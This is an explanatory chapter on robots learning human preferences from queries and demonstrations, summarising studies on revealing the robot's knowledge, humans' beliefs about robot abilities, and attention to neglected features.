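In a constructed example, the robot is sure that the stacking error should be 0. Its best trajectories have an average height of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

| Heights shown | Stacking errors shown | How well the question fits z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.58 |
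| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.96 |

The second question matches the robot's knowledge perfectly, but the two heights are close together, so her answer is less reliable. The third matches almost as well and gives her a clearer choice.

To test whether people read questions this way, Habibian and colleagues showed 50 online participants six sets of three questions from a robot arm. The robot always knew whether to finish above a bowl. In half the sets it was unsure only about its height, and in the other half it was also unsure how far to stay from a ball. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well the robot understood each preference, and gave lower ratings for the preferences it was unsure about (p < 0.001). In a second survey of 50 people, questions that conveyed everything at once worked about as well as questions that dealt with one preference at a time. The robot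 chose all these questions to be easy to read, so the surveys don't show how people interpret ordinary ones.

In simulations, users learned no more about the robot's learning from questions chosen only for information gain than from random questions, and the robot learned no more from questions chosen only to reveal what it knew than from random ones. The combined score did well on both counts if the simulated user remembered at least the last three questions. But the simulated users interpreted questions with the same formula that the robot used to choose them, so the studies with people are a better test.

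In the first study, ten people taught a Fetch robot three tasks, answering eight questions per task with each method. They found the combined method's questions easier, more revealing and better focused on what the robot was unsure about (p < 0.01 for each). Their ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly between the methods, though ten people could easily be too few to detect a modest difference.

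In the second study, the researchers recruited ten other people and secretly prevented the robot from learning one of three preferences in a sorting task. It could learn which shelf to use and how far back to place a cup, but not which cup to pick up. After twelve questions chosen by information gain, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned any of the three preferences. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the distance but not the cup.

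This is a practical example of a weakness that the misleading photo of the letter also illustrated, which is that information gain doesn't account for what the human believes afterwards. Participants saw every trajectory in full and still couldn't tell what the robot had learned. Being wrong about this matters if the human decides when to stop teaching, or uses her answers to correct a misunderstanding that the robot doesn't have.

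### Beliefs about the robot's abilities

A person who compares two clips of driving may consider what the car could do next as well as what it did. Dandekar and colleagues represent this with a policy π_belief, which is how the human expects the robot to behave after training. She judges each action by its advantage A, the amount by which it is better than what π_belief would do on average in that state:

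P(first preferred) = σ(α · (Σ γᵗA(first) − Σ γᵗA(second)))

Here α plays the role of β in the usual formula. As in the belief-aware answer model, her choice depends on her beliefs, but these are about the robot's future behaviour rather than a hidden part of the clip.

Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre saves time worth 1 and a crash is worth −20. For a participant who thinks the car would crash in 2% of such manoeuvres, overtaking is worth 0.6, and with α = 1 she prefers it to staying behind with probability 0.65. For a participant who thinks it would crash in 10%, overtaking is worth −1 and the probability is 0.27. Neither clip shows a crash, so a full-view robot would attribute the difference in their answers to what they value, even if they care equally about time and safety.

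#### How much a wrong belief can matter

Dandekar and colleagues call a human's belief about the robot ideal if the answers she gives under that belief lead the robot to the best policy it can learn from the available pairs. If the robot can learn any policy and gets unlimited error-free answers, the human should assume it will behave perfectly. Otherwise, she may need to allow for its limits.

Suppose her estimate of one action's value in one state differs from the ideal by δ. The expected return of the resulting policy, J_δ, then satisfies

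J_δ ≥ J* − δ / (1 − γ)

where J* is the expected return with the ideal belief. Her error changes the robot's behaviour only if it makes a worse action look best. That can happen only if the action is worse by less than δ, so the robot loses at most δ each time it visits the state. In the worst case it is always in that state, and a loss of δ at every step has a discounted total of δ / (1 − γ). If her estimates of several actions are wrong, the largest error takes the place of δ.

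With δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 5. A refined bound accounts for how often the robot visits the state. If 2% of the robot's discounted visits are to that state, the loss is at most 0.1. A mistaken belief about a rare state therefore causes little loss on average, unless the mistake is very large.

The proof assumes that the human compares single steps and makes no random errors, and that the robot follows every preference. It also assumes that the robot learns what to do in each state separately. A neural network doesn't learn this way, so a wrong answer about one state can change its behaviour in others.

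Dandekar and colleagues studied a less restricted case with a simulated robot on a grid of 49 squares, two of which are cliffs. The robot sometimes takes a random action instead of the one it has learned. The simulated human assumes a rate for these random actions, and that rate may be wrong. The table shows the robot's average return after training on the simulated human's preferences.

| Rate she assumes | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
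|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. Underestimating the robot often reduced the return more than overestimating it. The return fell by 6.2 when the human expected random actions 30% of the time from a robot that never took any, but by only 1.1 when she expected none from a robot that acted at random half the time. The relative harm of the two mistakes would presumably be different with a more dangerous cliff.

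#### Changing people's beliefs with a video

Dandekar and colleagues ran a study using videos from a driving simulator. They randomly assigned participants to first watch a car drive safely, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or watch no video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving along the same route, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other.

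The researchers collected data from 259 people and analysed the data from 138 of them, with 46 in each group. Most of the people they excluded had failed checks, such as whether they strongly preferred normal driving to a crash. They also used only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we pick one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crashes will be the more cautious of the pair about two-thirds of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so we can't tell whether the safe-driving video made people bolder or the crash video made them warier.

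A crash video might also make people more careful about driving in general, without changing what they think of this car. To check, right after the video the researchers asked both groups which skills the car should learn. The language model GPT-4 rated the replies and gave lower safety scores to those from the group that had seen crashes. This supports the idea that the video changed beliefs about the car, though it may also have made people more careful in general. If the videos also affected people's confidence, discarding the less confident answers could have exaggerated or hidden part of the effect.

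The study shows that beliefs about ability can change people's answers. It didn't train a car on these preferences, so it doesn't show how much worse the learned behaviour would be. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling people about the robot's known limits, or regularly showing them what its current policy does. They say the examples should be representative, because a company could use the same method to hide failures and get the answers it wants.

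### Finding what the human neglected

A person may also know all the relevant facts but fail to act on some of them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who guides a robot's arm to show it how to carry coffee. She keeps the cup upright but lets it pass at varying distances from a laptop. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy keeping the cup upright.

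They give each feature its own attention weight βᵢ, so that the probability of demonstrating trajectory s is

P(s) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(s) + β₂θ₂φ₂(s) + …)

where θᵢ is how much she values feature i. If βᵢ is 0, θᵢ has no effect on what she does, so every value of θᵢ fits her demonstrations equally well. If θᵢ is 0, the same is true of βᵢ. More demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two explanations.

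The robot can find the features for which the problem arises. A person who controls a feature carefully tends to keep it about the same in all her demonstrations, while a feature she neglects varies. Some features vary more than others anyway, so the robot simulates many policies that pursue each feature and many that ignore it, then compares her demonstrations with both groups.

Suppose her distance from the laptop varies by an amount seen in 40% of the simulated policies that ignore the laptop and 5% of those that avoid it. If she was equally likely beforehand to neglect the laptop or attend to it, the probability that she neglected it is now 89%. The robot compares all possible sets of neglected features in this way. A language model helps exclude features that probably don't matter, such as the distance from an apple.

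The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives the named feature a high attention weight and the other features low weights. It reverses these weights for the original demonstrations.

Merker and colleagues first tested this with a simulated arm and ten initial demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features. Up to five further demonstrations of the features the robot identified generally taught it more than demonstrations of random features. The advantage was smallest for height above the table, where the robot did well from the start because demonstrations that handled the other three features well happened to handle this one well too.

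#### Demonstrations from people

Twelve people then guided a real robot arm as it carried a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. The original demonstrations neglected either the laptop or people. For each of these two cases, each participant gave three new demonstrations under each of three conditions. In one condition, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed the participant the trajectory it currently considered best. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about.

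The researchers knew the reward they wanted the robot to learn, so they could measure its progress. They took the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest, averaged their true rewards, and divided by the range of true rewards in the test set. This score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its current behaviour. The advantage of naming the feature over each of the other conditions was statistically significant, but only about 4% of the range.

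Most of this benefit came from the attention weights. Without them, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature, about as much as it fell in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the weights in all three conditions, the results no longer differed significantly. The robot has good reason to use the weights only if it knows what the person was attending to, as it does after naming a feature.

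The explanation also seems to have changed how people gave demonstrations. Most participants reported emphasising the feature that the robot named, and the features it didn't name varied more, as if participants were less careful about them. Those who watched the robot's current behaviour often misidentified what was wrong with it, so seeing a mistake is not always enough to recognise it. However, participants didn't find the explanations less work, and as many preferred watching the robot as preferred getting an explanation.

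### Asking about what she neglected

Giving more demonstrations would mean more work for someone who already struggled to demonstrate the task, so in their later paper, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot follow up with preference queries instead. The robot first needs to correct its beliefs, because the original demonstrations may have made it confident of something false.

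Suppose a participant cares about the distance to a person but neglected it in her demonstrations, and the robot now assigns only a 5% probability that she cares. It could ask a question for which she would pick the safer trajectory with probability 0.88 if she cares and 0.5 if she doesn't. The robot expects to learn just 0.02 bits from this question, so it will probably ask about something else. It would expect to learn 0.13 bits if it considered both possibilities equally likely. If it asked three such questions and she picked the safer trajectory each time, its probability that she cares would rise from 5% to only 22%, whereas it would reach 85% if it had started at 50%.

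The robot therefore replaces its belief after the demonstrations with what Merker and colleagues call an informed prior. It approximates that belief by a normal distribution over the reward weights, then changes the distribution for each group of features:

- For features that the demonstrations taught well, it keeps the estimates and their uncertainty.
- For neglected features, it discards the estimates and treats all values as equally likely within the allowed range.
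- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it assumes weights near zero, and more firmly the more often the model gives that verdict when asked ten times.

Information gain then leads the robot to ask about the neglected features without any change to the score.

#### Attention weights for comparisons

The attention weights now go into the model of her answers:

P(first preferred) = σ(β₁w₁Δ₁ + β₂w₂Δ₂ + …)

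where wᵢ is how much she values feature i and Δᵢ is how much more of it the first trajectory has. Suppose the first trajectory stays one unit farther from the laptop, but passes one unit closer to a person. She gives a weight of 1 to distance from the laptop and 2 to distance from the person.

| What she attends to | Probability of picking the first trajectory |
|---|---|
| Both distances | 0.27 |
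| Only the laptop | 0.73 |
| Only the person | 0.12 |

Her values are the same in each row. But if she looks only at the laptop, a robot that assumes she considered both distances will conclude that she cares more about the laptop than about the person.

The robot can influence these weights by telling the human which feature it is uncertain about and asking her to focus on that feature. The robot then sets the weights of the neglected features to a positive number and all other weights to zero. A question is now useless to the robot if its two trajectories have the same values for the neglected features.

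#### Results in simulation

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm that carried either a utensil past a stove or a cup past a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones. They tried every way of neglecting one or two relevant features, which gave 20 cases in all. They compared their method with a standard one that also chose queries by information gain but started from the uncorrected belief.

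On average, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than the standard method after five queries and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference in a single case was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove task, when both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them had been neglected in the demonstrations. Correcting only the irrelevant features gave a smaller improvement, so much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading estimates for neglected features. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it lost useful information and started from a lower score.

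Explanations were less successful in the simulations. With one neglected feature, they helped at first, but the score later declined. The robot kept learning about the named feature but not how to balance it against the others. Its estimate of that feature's weight grew, and because the total size of the weights was limited, the other weights shrank.

Explanations have little chance to help in these simulations, because a simulated human without an explanation already attends perfectly to every feature. An explanation can't improve her attention, and following it only makes her ignore features she would otherwise have considered.

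#### Comparisons by people

Twelve people took part in a study of the coffee task. Each tried the standard prior and the informed prior, both with and without an explanation. In each of these four combinations, participants answered ten queries about a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten about one that had learned too little about the person. The researchers told participants what the robot should do and showed them three good trajectories. A simulated human had given the original demonstrations.

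The informed prior and the explanation each improved the score significantly after ten queries. They helped by similar amounts when used alone, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations had started to do harm by ten queries in some of the simulations, but they still helped real participants. One likely reason is that people don't attend to four features equally well without help. But the explanation also changes how the robot interprets the answers, so the study doesn't show how much participants' own judgements improved.

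Participants found queries with explanations easier to answer and understood their purpose better. Average workload fell from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100. But participants didn't rank the versions with explanations significantly higher, and some disliked having to concentrate on one feature. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise that feature over the others. The robot fails to learn this same trade-off when every answer is about one feature.

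Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with the twelve from the earlier study who had guided the robot's arm after an explanation. Answering queries was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm (3.8 against 31.7 on the same scale). Overall workload did not differ significantly (17.4 against 24.2).

In both studies, the robot always named the right feature because the researchers supplied it. They didn't test what people do when the robot names a feature those people hadn't neglected. Under the attention model, this mistake could be harmful because a person who follows the instruction would stop considering the feature that needed her attention.

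### Inattention and a blocked view

Inattention and a blocked view can have the same effect on a single answer. If the human ignores the distance to a person, or a cupboard hides that person from her, the distance doesn't influence her choice. An attention weight of zero describes both cases.

A reminder helps only in the first case, and in the second it can mislead the robot. Suppose the robot shows her two clips that look identical, one of a real grasp and one of a hovering hand, and asks her to focus on whether the hand holds the object. She can't tell, so she picks at random. But the robot has given grasping a high attention weight and expects her to choose the real grasp 88% of the time if she values it. The robot starts with equal probabilities that she values a grasp and that she doesn't care. If she picks each clip five times in ten questions, its probability that she values a grasp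 falls to about 1%.

Attention weights also can't represent a false belief. When she compares the hovering hand with a plain miss, neither clip contains a grasp, so the clips don't differ in that feature and its attention weight has no effect. Explaining her choice still requires a belief-aware answer model.

The robot could ask a person the same question before and after a reminder. If her answers become more consistent, she was probably not paying enough attention before. If she still answers at random about a feature she is known to value, she probably can't see the difference, and the robot should show her more. But like any repeated question, this won't reveal that a person is confidently wrong. The studies by Bıyık, Habibian, Dandekar, Merker and their colleagues didn't test this case, because none deliberately hid part of a trajectory from the participants.
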